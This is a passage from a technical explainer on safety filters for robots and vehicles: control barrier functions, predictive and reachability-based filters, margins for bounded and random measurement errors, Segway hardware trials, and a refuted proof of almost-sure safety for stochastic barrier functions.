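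If every plan must end at a standstill, it has to be long enough for the vehicle to stop. Stopping from 8 metres per second takes 4 seconds, or 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. A filter that planned only 1 second ahead would limit the vehicle to 2 metres per second. A larger terminal set that included states in which the vehicle is still moving would remove this limit, but the engineer would then need to know which of those states are safe, which is what *h* describes.

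Wabersich and Zeilinger also cover models learned from data, which are never exact. They surround the predicted path with a tube that widens into the future, and tighten the limits so the whole tube stays safe. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability instead of certainty. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

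### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state that the system could get to, rather than the one possible future that a plan describes. Kochdumper and colleagues calculate this set for all available actions at once and track which action leads to which part of it, so they can rule out every action that could lead to an unsafe state.

Suppose the vehicle holds one acceleration *a* for a second, starting at 8 metres per second, while wind and slope change its acceleration by up to 0.4 m/s² either way. It travels 8 + *a*/2 metres, give or take 0.2. If an obstacle is 8.5 metres ahead, any acceleration up to 0.6 m/s² avoids a collision during that second under any of these disturbances. The vehicle will still crash soon afterwards, because it needs 16 metres to stop. A forward reachable set therefore has to cover enough time, or end in states that are known to be safe, like a backup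 plan.

Kochdumper and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation to find the safe action nearest to the proposed one when the safe region has dents or separate pieces. The method can also choose between distinct alternatives.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead works backwards from the collision states to find every state from which no available action can prevent a collision under worst-case disturbances. It produces a value function, which gives the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. For the vehicle approaching the wall, this function is exactly *d* − *v*²/4.

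The software usually calculates the value function on a grid of states, which quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, a grid for the vehicle's distance and speed has 10,000 points, and a grid for six variables has a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables and says that even small problems take seconds to minutes. The result also applies only to the obstacles included in the calculation, so a robot that discovers another obstacle would need a new calculation.

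| Method | Needed in advance | Calculated at every step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Model and a valid *h* | Small quadratic program | Finding *h* |
| Predictive filter | Model and terminal safe set | Complete backup plan | Computing time and model errors |
| Forward reachable set | Model and limits on disturbances | Set for all actions, then a projection | Covering enough time without forbidding too much |
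| Backward reachable set | Value function for the known obstacles | Value and slope at the current state | Many variables and new obstacles |

Kochdumper and colleagues argue for forward reachable sets. They say barrier functions often exclude many safe states and make it hard to account for actuator limits, disturbances and measurement errors, and that predictive filters often cannot guarantee safety under such errors when the system is nonlinear. But they acknowledge that barrier functions can guarantee safety indefinitely if the surroundings don't change. The loss of safe states also comes from a poor choice of *h* rather than from the method itself. The vehicle's *h* includes every state from which the vehicle can still stop, although a small γ forbids some safe actions.

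### What the guarantee assumes

All these methods depend on conditions that a real machine may not meet. For a control barrier function, the guarantee needs the following:

- The layer knows the exact state. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 1 metre, a vehicle at 8 metres per second that starts full braking at a reading of 16 metres hits the wall at 2 metres per second. Dean and colleagues note that researchers often assume perfect measurements, and they propose a version for measurement errors of limited size.
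- The model is correct. If a wet road reduces the braking limit to 1.5 m/s², a vehicle that brakes from 16 metres hits the wall at 4 metres per second.
- The actuators can deliver every correction that the layer may require.
- The layer updates fast enough. The continuous theorem assumes a correction at every instant. If the vehicle holds 8 metres per second until *h* is zero and then brakes 0.1 seconds late, it hits the wall at about 1.8 metres per second.
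- The function *h* is valid. Its safe set must contain no harmful states, and every state in it must offer an action that satisfies the limit.

If engineers soften the constraint with a slack variable, the guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. Derajić adds that penalizing the square of the slack, unlike the proportional penalty in the previous section, generally leaves a little slack whenever the layer has to correct an action, however large the penalty is.

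### Faults that remain with perfect sensors

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that *h* will not become negative. The machine may still fail to finish its task, and quantities the constraint doesn't cover may exceed reasonable limits.

A safety layer can cause a robot to stop at an unwanted resting point. Suppose a robot's policy always steers it straight toward a goal on the other side of a wide, flat wall. The layer removes the part of the movement that points into the wall, so the robot slides along it until it is directly opposite the goal. There, the whole command points into the wall, so the layer cancels it and the robot stays put. If the obstacle were a round post, a small sideways push would free the robot. Choi and colleagues cite several earlier studies of such resting points and deadlocks. An aircraft that has to keep moving can't get stuck this way,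 but the same conflict between policy and layer could make it repeat a loop forever, called a limit cycle.

Choi and colleagues studied a more surprising fault, in which the layer protects one quantity while another grows without limit. Their simplest example has three quantities. The layer must keep *x*₁ at zero or above, *x*₂ is the rate at which *x*₁ changes, and the controller sets the rate at which *x*₂ changes. The third quantity has no limit of its own, and it changes at the rate

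3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *kx*₃

With *k* = −1, *x*₃ tends to shrink by itself, and all three quantities settled down in the simulation with or without the layer. With *k* = 1, *x*₃ tends to grow. The original controller could still bring it under control on its own, but with the layer, *x*₃ grew explosively.

To pull a positive *x*₃ back down, the controller has to make 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ negative, which means letting *x*₁ fall fast. The layer prevents this because it keeps both *x*₁ and 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at zero or above, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ is their sum. Once *x*₃ is positive, it therefore grows at least exponentially. The original controller had kept *x*₁ above zero without the layer, so the corrections that caused the instability were not needed to enforce the original limit.

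For linear systems with a single control input, Choi and colleagues prove that their safety condition holds only if the unconstrained quantities are stable on their own. This requirement can be looser for nonlinear systems, because the controller can sometimes use the protected quantity to stabilize the others. The conditions then include a large enough γ, but meeting them ensures only that some permitted controller keeps everything bounded, not that every policy behind the layer will.

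They tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a limit of 60 degrees on the pole's tilt. A plain safety layer kept the pole within the limit but let the cart drift away. A controller designed to steady the cart as well still failed with γ = 2 but succeeded with γ = 10. In another version, where the machine could also twist the pole directly, adding a second constraint on the cart's position and speed stopped the drift without breaking the tilt limit.

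These results assume that the actuators have unlimited strength. A large γ helped here, but it also lets a machine approach its limit faster and may require harder corrections. With weak actuators, an engineer may be unable to choose a γ that is large enough to help but small enough to keep the corrections feasible.

### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

For the braking vehicle, an engineer writes the model, the braking limit, the formula for *h* and the value of γ by hand. A predictive filter replaces the formula with a search, but the engineer still supplies the constraints, the terminal set and the length of the plan. Reachability software calculates the boundary of the safe set, though usually from a hand-written model and hand-set limits on disturbances.

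The formula for *h* is hard to write because it has to reflect the best possible future from every state. Deriving it takes a few lines of algebra when there is one wall and the vehicle can only brake. If the vehicle can also steer, *h* depends on its direction and the shape of the obstacle, and if the obstacle moves, the safe set moves too. Limits can also conflict: a vehicle with a wall ahead and a lorry close behind may have a valid *h* for each, but no action that satisfies both.

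Wabersich and colleagues offer a solution for linear systems with convex limits. Existing software can calculate a set in which such a system can always remain, and they turn that set into a barrier function:

*h* = 1 − (the factor by which the set must grow or shrink for the state to lie on its edge)

The value of *h* is 1 at the centre of the set, 0 on the edge, and −1 at twice the edge's distance from the centre. In a test on an electric motor that needed a new command every 150 microseconds, the calculation took at most about 28 microseconds.

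For more complicated robots, Derajić trains neural networks to approximate the backward reachability calculation. The networks learn only how much to subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle, which for the braking vehicle would be the stopping distance. This amount is never negative, so the network cannot label a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. One version handles systems with up to 13 state variables, well beyond the usual limit for grids. But the network may still subtract too little, and near the edge of the safe set a small error is enough to turn a negative *h* into a positive one.

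## When the measurement error has a known limit

With an ordinary safety layer, a measurement error can cause a violation as large as the error itself. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the policy proposed (1, 1), the sensitivities *g* were (3, 4), the signal was 0 and the limit was 2. If the sensor reads the signal 0.5 too low, the layer starts from −0.5 and predicts a signal of 6.5, which is 4.5 over the limit. The short formula gives a multiplier of 4.5/25 = 0.18, so the layer sends (0.46, 0.28) to the motors, for a predicted signal of exactly 2. The true signal rises to 3 × 0.46 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.5, because the correction stops at the boundary and leaves no margin for the error.

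An error in the other direction does no harm but wastes performance. If the sensor reads 0.5 too high, the layer sends (0.34, 0.12) and the true signal reaches only 1.5.

If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 0.5, they can lower the limit from 2 to 1.5. The layer then responds to the low reading with (0.4, 0.2), and the true signal reaches exactly 2. But when the sensor reads 0.5 too high, the true signal stops at 1. A fixed margin can therefore keep the true signal below the original limit by twice the largest error.

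This repair works because only the signal was wrong. In most machines, the sensitivities *g* also depend on the state, so a wrong reading makes them wrong too. The layer multiplies *g* by the action, so the effect of this error grows with the size of the action, and no fixed margin can cover every action.

### A margin that grows with the action

Dean and colleagues require an action to be safe in every state that could have produced the reading. They can't check these states one by one, because there are infinitely many, so they use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change as the state changes. If a quantity has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the state estimate is off by at most 0.1, the value calculated from that estimate is off by at most 0.3.

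In the example, suppose the engineer has worked out that the signal may be off by 0.5 and that the error in *g*, itself a list of two numbers, has a length of at most 0.5. The worst error in *g* points in the same direction as the action and adds 0.5 × |*a*| to the next signal, where |*a*| is the length of the action. With a reading of −0.5, the constraint becomes

−0.5 + 3*a*₁ + 4*a*₂ + 0.5 + 0.5|*a*| ≤ 2

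The nearest action that satisfies it is about (0.35, 0.19). The next signal predicted from the estimated sensitivities is 1.8 after the correction for the reading, which leaves 0.2 to allow for errors in *g*.

The short formula no longer applies, because the |*a*| term curves the boundary. The permitted region is still convex, because it is the set of actions that satisfy a linear constraint for every possible *g*. Finding the nearest permitted action is now a second-order cone program, which standard software solves reliably, though with more computation than a quadratic program.

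For a barrier function *h*, write *ŝ* for the measured state and ε for the largest possible error. As before, *f* is the rate of change of *h* with an action of zero. *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ are the Lipschitz constants of *f*, γ*h* and *g*. The layer requires

*f*(*ŝ*) + *g*(*ŝ*)·*a* − ε(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃|*a*|) ≥ −γ*h*(*ŝ*)

Dean and colleagues call *h* a measurement-robust control barrier function if, for every reading that a safe state can produce, some action satisfies this inequality with a small margin. They prove that the ordinary guarantee then holds despite the error, as long as the layer always picks such an action and, as before, its actions don't jump.

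Moving from the measured state to the true one changes *f* by at most *K*₁ε, γ*h* by at most *K*₂ε, and *g*·*a* by at most *K*₃ε|*a*|. The margin is the sum of these three amounts, so the action also satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at the true state. The ordinary theorem therefore applies.

Suppose the braking vehicle from the previous section has an exact speed reading, but its distance reading may be off by up to 1 metre. The distance does not appear in *f* or *g*, so the margin is γ × 1 and the layer behaves as if the wall were 1 metre closer. At 8 metres per second, it applies full braking at a reading of 17 metres instead of 16. If the sensor overestimates the distance by a metre, the vehicle stops exactly at the wall, whereas with the ordinary layer it hit the wall at 2 metres per second. If the sensor underestimates by a metre, the vehicle stops 2 metres short.

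The theorem treats the error as a fixed function of the state, so the same state always produces the same reading. It also assumes that no two states produce the same reading. These assumptions fit a miscalibrated camera better than a sensor with random noise, which the next section covers.

### The Segway in simulation and on the floor

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. The safe set limited a combination of its pitch angle and pitch rate. In the first test, the simulator subtracted a constant 0.2 from the pitch reading, presumably in radians. From the same starting point, the standard filter let the machine leave the safe set, while the robust filter, which assumed errors of up to 0.2, kept it inside.

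The second test replaced the constant offset with a learned estimator, which computed the Segway's position and pitch from images that a virtual camera took 15 times per second. The researchers trained it on 800 images covering a grid of positions and angles. The training labels were imprecise because they came from a simulated motion sensor with random noise. The standard filter again let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter kept it inside.

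The largest estimation error was 0.183 in the standard run and 0.201 in the robust run. The robust run stayed safe, but its error slightly exceeded the assumed limit of 0.2, so the theorem's conditions did not strictly hold. The excess did no harm, probably because a margin built from worst cases is usually larger than necessary. The Lipschitz constants were also estimates, taken from the steepest slopes between neighbouring points on a grid. A steeper slope between two grid points would make the margin too small. The runs show that the method can work with a learned camera model, but the theorem does not guarantee this result.

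The first hardware trial came a year later, in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021). The team drove a Segway at 1 metre per second towards a line 2 metres from its starting point. A stereo camera estimated its position. Wheel encoders and a motion sensor measured its speed and tilt accurately enough that the team made the layer robust only to position errors.

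To brake, a Segway must first tilt back, which requires its wheels to roll forwards briefly. A limit on position alone would therefore take effect too late. Cosner and colleagues combined the robust margin with a backup controller that balances the machine. At each step, the layer predicted one second of the backup manoeuvre and applied the robust constraint at several points along it. It solved the resulting cone program 250 times per second on the Segway's own computer.

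The error limit of 0.4 metres came from comparing the camera's estimates with those of a motion-capture system, which tracks a machine from outside with several cameras. With the standard filter, the true position crossed the line after 6.7 seconds while the estimated position stayed behind it. The robust filter kept both positions behind the line. A simulation with a constant error of 0.4 metres gave the same results, except that the standard filter failed after 3 seconds.

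The trial shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real balancing machine and that a real camera's error can make the ordinary filter fail. It is weaker evidence that an error limit will hold elsewhere. The team could measure the limit because motion capture gave them the true position, a measurement that a robot at work doesn't have. A camera that stays within 0.4 metres in one laboratory may drift further in a dim corridor. The margin also takes up about a fifth of the 2-metre course, even when the camera is accurate.

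### The largest error the method can tolerate

A stronger correction does not always help when the layer is unsure of its effects. Each additional unit of action can raise the rate of change of *h* by the length of *g*, but it also increases the margin by ε*K*₃. If the gain is larger than the loss, a strong enough action will satisfy the constraint, assuming the motors can deliver it. If the loss is larger, the best choice is to do nothing, and the constraint holds only if the system is safe enough by itself. A permitted action is therefore certain to exist if ε is smaller than the larger of

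|*g*| / *K*₃ and (*f* + γ*h*) / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

at every measured state. With a *g* of length 5 and a *K*₃ of 10, for example, the layer can tolerate an error just below 0.5.

An engineer who checks the condition before the machine runs knows which true states are in the safe set, but not which readings they will produce. Dean and colleagues therefore restate the condition for true states, which halves the tolerable error, to 0.25 in the example. It halves because the reading may lie ε from the true state and the layer protects against states up to ε from the reading, which can be up to 2ε from the true state.

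Beyond this limit, a barrier function that is valid with perfect sensors may no longer be valid. This can happen with the braking vehicle even when there is no danger. Suppose it is parked half a metre from the wall, and its distance sensor, which may be off by 1 metre, reads 0.8 metres. At zero speed, *f* and *g* are both zero, so the constraint requires γ × (0.8 − 1) to be zero or positive. This value is negative whatever the acceleration, so the layer reports that nothing is permitted, although staying parked is safe.

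Dean and colleagues soften the constraint with a slack variable, which removes the guarantee. They say only that the effect on safety can be understood as long as the slack stays small. The alternative is to assume a smaller error than the real one, but the theorem does not cover that case.

The Lipschitz margin can also rule out actions that are safe in every possible state, because it adds up worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose an unknown error *e* lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the layer needs an action *a* with

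(1 + 2*e*) × *a* ≥ 1 + 2*e*

An action of 1 satisfies this for every *e*, because both sides change together. The Lipschitz calculation treats the two sides separately. It combines the weakest possible effect, 0.2, with the highest possible requirement, 1.8, and gives a minimum action of 9. If the motors can only deliver 5, the layer finds no permitted action, even though 1 would work.

*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) avoids this by keeping the shared state in the calculation. Its method searches for the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the uncertainty set. This creates an infinite list of constraints, which the method uses duality, a standard technique in optimisation, to replace with a problem that software can solve. The layer loses less performance, but it still needs a set that is certain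 to contain the true state.

### Average error is the wrong measure

Machine learning researchers usually judge a camera model by its average error on test images, but the proof needs a limit on the error at every point. The largest error can be far above the average. If an estimator is off by 2 centimetres on 99 per cent of images and by 1 metre on the rest, its average error is about 3 centimetres. At 15 images per second, a one-metre error would occur about every 7 seconds. Dean and colleagues point out this mismatch, though in their own experiment they also chose the camera model's settings to minimise the average error.

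They propose collecting training data according to how much error each state can tolerate. Their simplified model limits the error at a state to

*Lr* + σ / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples within distance *r* of the state. The first term accounts for how much the right answer can change within that distance, and the second accounts for noise in the labels, which averages out as *n* grows.

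If *Lr* is 0.05 and σ is 0.5, a state that tolerates an error of 0.15 needs more than 25 examples nearby, one that tolerates 0.1 needs more than 100, and one that tolerates 0.06 needs more than 2,500. At a tolerance of 0.05, no number of examples is enough unless the engineer makes *r* smaller, which leaves fewer examples nearby. Training images should therefore be densest in the states with the least room for error, which may not be the states the machine visits most.

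The formula gives engineers a useful target but not a complete proof. For the simple type of estimator behind it, the limit holds with high probability at any one chosen point, and Dean and colleagues say that extending the limit to a whole region is not straightforward. The formula also assumes that the camera model will operate under the same conditions as in training, so it does not cover a dirty lens or a new background, which changes the relation between image and state.

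### A design that needs no error limit

In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) study what the layer can do when nobody knows the size of the measurement error in advance. They treat the difference between the action the layer sends for the measured state and the one it would have sent for the true state as a disturbance to the controls.

A push of size *e* can lower the rate of change of *h* by at most |*g*| × *e*. Their constraint therefore has a margin that depends on *g* instead of on the error:

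*f*(*ŝ*) + *g*(*ŝ*)·*a* ≥ −γ*h*(*ŝ*) + *m*₁|*g*(*ŝ*)| + *m*₂|*g*(*ŝ*)|²

The engineer chooses the positive numbers *m*₁ and *m*₂. If the push is no larger than *m*₁, the first part of the margin covers it and the system stays in the original safe set. If it is larger, the second part limits the damage, and *h* never falls below

−(*e* − *m*₁)² / (4*m*₂γ)

With all three parameters set to 1, a push of 1 causes no violation, a push of 2 can lower *h* to −0.25, and a push of 3 can lower it to −1. Protection weakens gradually as the push grows, whereas Dean and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee once the error exceeds the assumed limit.

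The margin is zero wherever *g* is zero, since a wrong action can do no harm where actions have no effect on *h*. A permitted action therefore exists wherever the ordinary constraint allows one, as long as the actuators have unlimited strength. The parked vehicle is no longer a problem if the distance reading is not negative.

An engineer can build the layer without knowing the error limit, but needs it to work out whether the machine will stay in the original safe set or how far outside it may go. The engineer also needs to know how much the layer's action can change between nearby states. Larger values of *m*₁ and *m*₂ increase the margin, but they can make the layer react sharply to tiny changes in the reading. The same measurement error then causes a larger push, and the protection may get worse. The paper recommends starting with small values and raising them gradually.

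Their main theorem covers errors only up to a second, larger threshold, which is narrower than the introduction's claim that the system stays within bounds at any level of uncertainty. A corollary covers errors of every size, but it requires a limit on how fast the layer's action changes with the state everywhere, not just near the safe set.

The tests were simulations with errors chosen to make the machine appear further from its limits than it was. In one, a wheeled robot had to stay in a corridor, within 1 unit of its centre line, while following a winding path that led outside the corridor. The ordinary filter failed with an error parameter as small as 0.1. With only the squared part of the margin, the robot strayed less but still left the corridor. With both parts, it stayed inside as long as the error did not exceed a threshold.

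At the highest settings, with *m*₁ and *m*₂ both at 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed its path. A margin sized for the worst-case error hurts performance when the actual errors are small, and this design still has that drawback.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also compared their design with the older measurement-robust version on a system with one state variable that had to stay between −1 and 1. They started it at 1.3, outside the safe set. When the measurement error exceeded a certain size, the state grew without limit under the older method but stayed bounded under theirs. This is an advantage for machines that get pushed out of their safe set, but it doesn't contradict the older theorem, which only covers systems that start inside.

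### Adjusting the margin while the robot moves

Fixed values of *m*₁ and *m*₂ apply the same caution everywhere, even when the sensors are working well. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) recalculates both at every step. The software samples 100 states within the current error limit of the estimate, calculates the action the layer would choose in each, and finds the largest difference from the action at the estimate. It then searches a grid of values for the pair that minimizes how far the system could go outside the safe set.

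This requires a running estimate of the error. The test robot, which moved on tracks, found its position by visual-inertial odometry, a method that combines camera images with measured accelerations and rotations. The uncertainty in the position estimate grows until the robot gets a new fix. The odometry software calculates this uncertainty, and the researchers used the 95 per cent confidence interval as the error limit.

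The robot had to follow a winding path around two round obstacles on a raised concrete platform. With no margin, it drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With fixed margins, it stayed safe but braked early and kept far from its path. A third version reduced the margin when the robot was far from its limits but ignored the changing quality of the position estimate, and it violated the safety limit. The version that adjusted to the error stayed safe and followed the path most closely. Its time off the path, as the researchers measured it, was 16.6 seconds, compared with 35.8 for the fixed margins.

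In simulation, the distance-based version was just as safe as the others and about as efficient as the adaptive one. The simulator kept the range of errors constant, but on the real robot it changed over time. An engineer who relied on the simulation could have chosen a design that failed in practice.

Daş and colleagues' theorem assumes an error limit that always holds, but the error falls outside a 95 per cent interval about one time in twenty, even if the odometry software estimates its own accuracy correctly. The 100 samples may also miss the worst state. The search took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available per step on this robot's computer, which left little time for a finer search. The trial is good evidence that adjusting the margin makes a robot less conservative, but the theorem's strict guarantee does not cover the running robot.

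### Staying where a safe action exists

If the error is large enough, two states that fit the same reading may need opposite corrections. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives an example in which a single position *x* must stay between −1 and 1. Without control, *x* drifts away from the centre, and it moves faster the further out it is. The example uses *h* = 1 − *x*² and γ = 1.

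Suppose the reading is 0 and the error may be as large as 0.7. The constraint requires a push of at least 0.34 to the left if the system is really at 0.7, and to the right if it is at −0.7. No action satisfies both requirements, even though a reading of 0 is as far from both edges as possible.

The choice of γ is part of the problem here. With γ = 2, an action of zero is acceptable in both states, and a permitted action exists for every other reading too. But if the error can reach 1, the system could be at either edge when the reading is 0, and no value of γ helps.

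A layer that only looks for a permitted action at the current step can lead the machine into a region where no action is permitted. The paper demonstrated this with a simulated system that had two state variables, each measured with an error of up to 0.5, and had to stay outside an ellipse. Several runs ended in such a region even with the duality-based method, which finds a permitted action whenever one exists. At this error, no measurement-robust barrier function of the original kind can be built from the same *h*.

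They add a second barrier that keeps the system in states where the direction of the safe push is always known. In the ellipse example, a line through the centre separates the states where a positive push increases *h* from those where a negative push does. If the system starts and stays on the positive side, any large enough positive push satisfies the original constraint in every state consistent with the measurement. The second barrier also requires a positive push, so the two never conflict. In other systems, the second barrier may have the same problem as the first and need a third, which is why they call the method recursive.

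In the simulation, the system avoided both the ellipse and the region without permitted actions, despite random errors of up to 0.5. But it can never cross the dividing line, even far from the ellipse, where crossing would be harmless.

The paper also points out that the layer can ignore states outside the safe set, since a system that starts inside the set and always receives a permitted action never leaves it. The parked vehicle's sensor reading is compatible with a position inside the wall, but the layer can rule that position out. The worst remaining position has an *h* of zero, and staying still satisfies the constraint there.

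The method works only if the recursion ends with a barrier on which a push always has an effect in the same direction, and for some systems that direction also has to be the right one. A system that must keep its position between −1 and 1 does not meet this condition. A second barrier that confined it to the left half would require a push to the right at −1 and to the left near the centre, and a large measurement error would again make it impossible to tell which was needed. The proofs do cover many cases where a machine has to stay clear of a single rounded obstacle.

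They also assume a set that is certain to contain the true state, a single control input and unlimited actuators. The last assumption matters because the second barrier guarantees only that a push has some small minimum effect on *h*. In the ellipse simulation that minimum was 0.1, so cancelling a shortfall of 1 in the constraint could take a push of 10. A machine with weak motors could still reach a state where the permitted action takes more force than they can produce. Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the recursive method only in simulation.

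## When the noise is random and has no fixed limit

Worst-case methods need a set that is certain to contain the true state, and many sensors cannot provide one. Engineers often describe sensor errors with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in which larger errors quickly become rarer but never impossible. With errors like these, a safety layer can only make violations unlikely over a stated period.

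### Why half of all steps break the limit

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Its policy always pushes towards the wall, and at every step the layer allows the largest advance that the distance reading permits. If *d* is the true distance and *e* is the sensor's error, the reading is *d* + *e* and the permitted advance is *d* + *e* − 1. A negative value means that the robot has to back away. After the step, the true distance is

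*d* − (*d* + *e* − 1) = 1 − *e*

The robot therefore ends up too close whenever the reading was too high. If the errors are symmetric around zero, that happens in half of all steps. A better sensor makes the violations smaller but no less frequent. With Gaussian errors, the average violation is 8 centimetres if the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, and 8 millimetres if it is 1 centimetre.

The result is worse if the robot can stop but not reverse, because each reading that is too high can move it closer to the limit and no later reading can move it back. After ten steps, the probability that it has crossed the limit is 99.9 per cent.

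Approaching more gradually helps less than one might expect. With *h* = *d* − 1 and the discrete-time barrier condition, the layer allows *h* to lose only a share γ of its measured value per step, so

*h*(next) = (1 − γ) × *h*(now) − γ*e*

With γ = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the robot's distance settles into a spread of about 2.3 centimetres. But it is centred on the limit, so in the long run the robot is still too close half the time.

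The harm from these errors also depends on the policy. If the policy rarely went near the wall, the layer would rarely intervene and the errors would do little harm. But a policy that earns more reward close to the limit will behave much like the one in the example.

### Margins and accumulated risk

With a margin of *m* metres, the distance after each step is 1 + *m* − *e*, so the robot breaks its limit only when the error exceeds *m*. The table shows the risk for Gaussian errors that are independent between steps. At ten steps per second, an hour has 36,000 steps.

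| Margin, in standard deviations | Risk per step | At least one violation in 100 steps | At least one violation in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 2 | 2.3% | 90% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 0.13% | 13% | Almost certain |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 1% |

For a sensor with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a margin of five standard deviations is half a metre. The engineer also has to trust the Gaussian curve for errors so rare that a test may never produce one. If the sensor misreads by a whole metre once in 10,000 readings, perhaps because of a reflection, the robot will break its limit about 3.6 times an hour despite the margin.

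### What averaging and filtering can repair

Averaging independent readings reduces the random part of the error. Its standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of readings, so four readings halve it and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. A moving robot can't simply average old readings, because they were taken at positions it has since left.

A Kalman filter solves this by predicting the current state from the last estimate and the last action, then moving that prediction part of the way towards the new reading. How far it moves depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading each are. Suppose the sensor has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the robot's actual movement differs from the command by a random 1 centimetre per step. The filter's estimate settles at a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres, so a margin of three standard deviations shrinks from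 30 centimetres to about 9.

Successive estimates share most of their data, so their errors are no longer independent. The robot has fewer separate chances to break its limit than it would have with the independent errors assumed in the table, but each violation tends to last longer.

Neither averaging nor filtering removes a lasting bias. If every reading is 10 centimetres too high, so is their average, and so is the estimate from a filter that assumes unbiased noise. Filtering can even make the outcome worse, because it justifies a smaller margin. With this bias, the robot breaks its limit in about 2 per cent of steps when it uses raw readings and a margin of 30 centimetres, but in more than half when it uses the filter and its margin of 9 centimetres. The filter can estimate the bias only if it has other information that reveals it, such as readings from a second sensor.

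### The refuted claim of certain safety

Disturbances raise a similar problem even when the layer knows the exact state. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, considered machines that random pushes disturb continuously, and adapted the barrier condition by applying it to the average:

expected rate of change of *h* ≥ −*h*

The paper claimed that a machine whose actions always satisfy this condition stays in its safe set forever with probability one. That would have been remarkable, because the condition is as easy to enforce as the ordinary one and needs no margin for large pushes.

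The claim is false, as *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows with a simple system. An uncontrolled point moves along a line by Brownian motion, wandering at random with no preferred direction. The safe set is every position from zero upwards, so *h* is the position itself. The point's average position does not change, so the expected rate of change of *h* is zero, which is never less than −*h* inside the safe set. The condition holds, but the point still wanders below zero. If it starts at 1 and its position has a variance of 1 after one second, the chance that it has crossed zero is about 32 per cent by then and 92 per cent after 100 seconds.

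The ordinary barrier condition slows every approach to the edge of the safe set, but Clark's condition slows only the average movement toward it. The random movement is as strong at the edge as in the middle.

The error in the proof was harder to spot. Clark divided time into intervals at the moments when *h* crosses a chosen level, and compared *h* with a second random process that was easier to analyse. The comparison held on each interval, and the proof extended it from one interval to the next. The proof therefore covers all future time only if the intervals do. But once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times in any period afterwards, no matter how short. As So and colleagues show, all the crossing times in the proof then coincide. The intervals after the first have no length, so the proof covers only the time until *h* first reaches the level.

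They list five later works that had relied on the claim. Clark's paper also contained a version with a barrier that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, such as 1/*h*. Its proof used the same argument, but So and colleagues proved that guarantee a different way, and it still holds.

In terms of *h*, the condition requires an average push of roughly σ²/*h* away from the edge when *h* is small, where σ is the strength of the noise in *h*. With σ = 1, the push must be about 10 when *h* is 0.1 and about 100 when *h* is 0.01. No motor can supply a push that grows without limit. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already noted that the control inputs need to be unbounded at the boundary.

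A push that becomes infinite at the edge can still fail to keep the system from reaching it if the push grows too slowly. For constant noise and a push of 1/√*h*, So and colleagues prove that the system still has some chance of reaching the edge. A push of at least σ²/(2*h*) prevents this.

### The risk over a fixed number of steps

A controller that acts at intervals can't use even this remedy, because one large disturbance between two corrections may push the machine out of the safe set. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the next position is the action plus a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 1, and the position must stay between −1 and 1. The best action is always zero, but the chance of leaving the safe set is still about 32 per cent at each step and about 98 per cent over ten steps.

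A proof can still limit the probability of leaving within a given number of steps. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, adapted such a bound from earlier work by Kushner. Suppose that *h* never exceeds a ceiling *M*, and that the layer keeps the expected next value of *h* at or above (1 − γ) times its current value. For a run of *K* steps, of which the machine has completed *k*, define

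*W* = *M* − (1 − γ)^(*K* − *k*) × *h*

*W* is never negative, because *h* is at most *M*. The expected value of *W* never rises, because the factor in front of *h* grows enough at each step to offset the permitted fall in *h*. *W* exceeds *M* exactly when *h* is negative, meaning the machine has left the safe set.

Ville's inequality covers quantities of this kind. If a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises, the probability that it ever exceeds a level is at most its starting value divided by that level. Here the level is *M* and the starting value is *M* − (1 − γ)^*K* × *h*₀, where *h*₀ is the initial *h*. Therefore

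probability of leaving within *K* steps ≤ 1 − (*h*₀/*M*) × (1 − γ)^*K*

If *h* starts at 90 per cent of its ceiling, γ is 0.01 and the run lasts 100 steps, the limit is 67 per cent, which is valid but of little use to an engineer. For a run of 1,000 steps, it exceeds 99.9 per cent.

The bound is weak because it has to cover every kind of noise that satisfies the condition on average. For example, a disturbance might usually do nothing but have a 1 per cent chance at each step of knocking the machine from *h* = *M* to just below zero. The expected next value is then almost exactly 99 per cent of *M*. The machine has a 63 per cent chance of leaving the safe set within 100 steps, which is what the formula gives for a start at *M*. A tighter bound needs more information about the noise.

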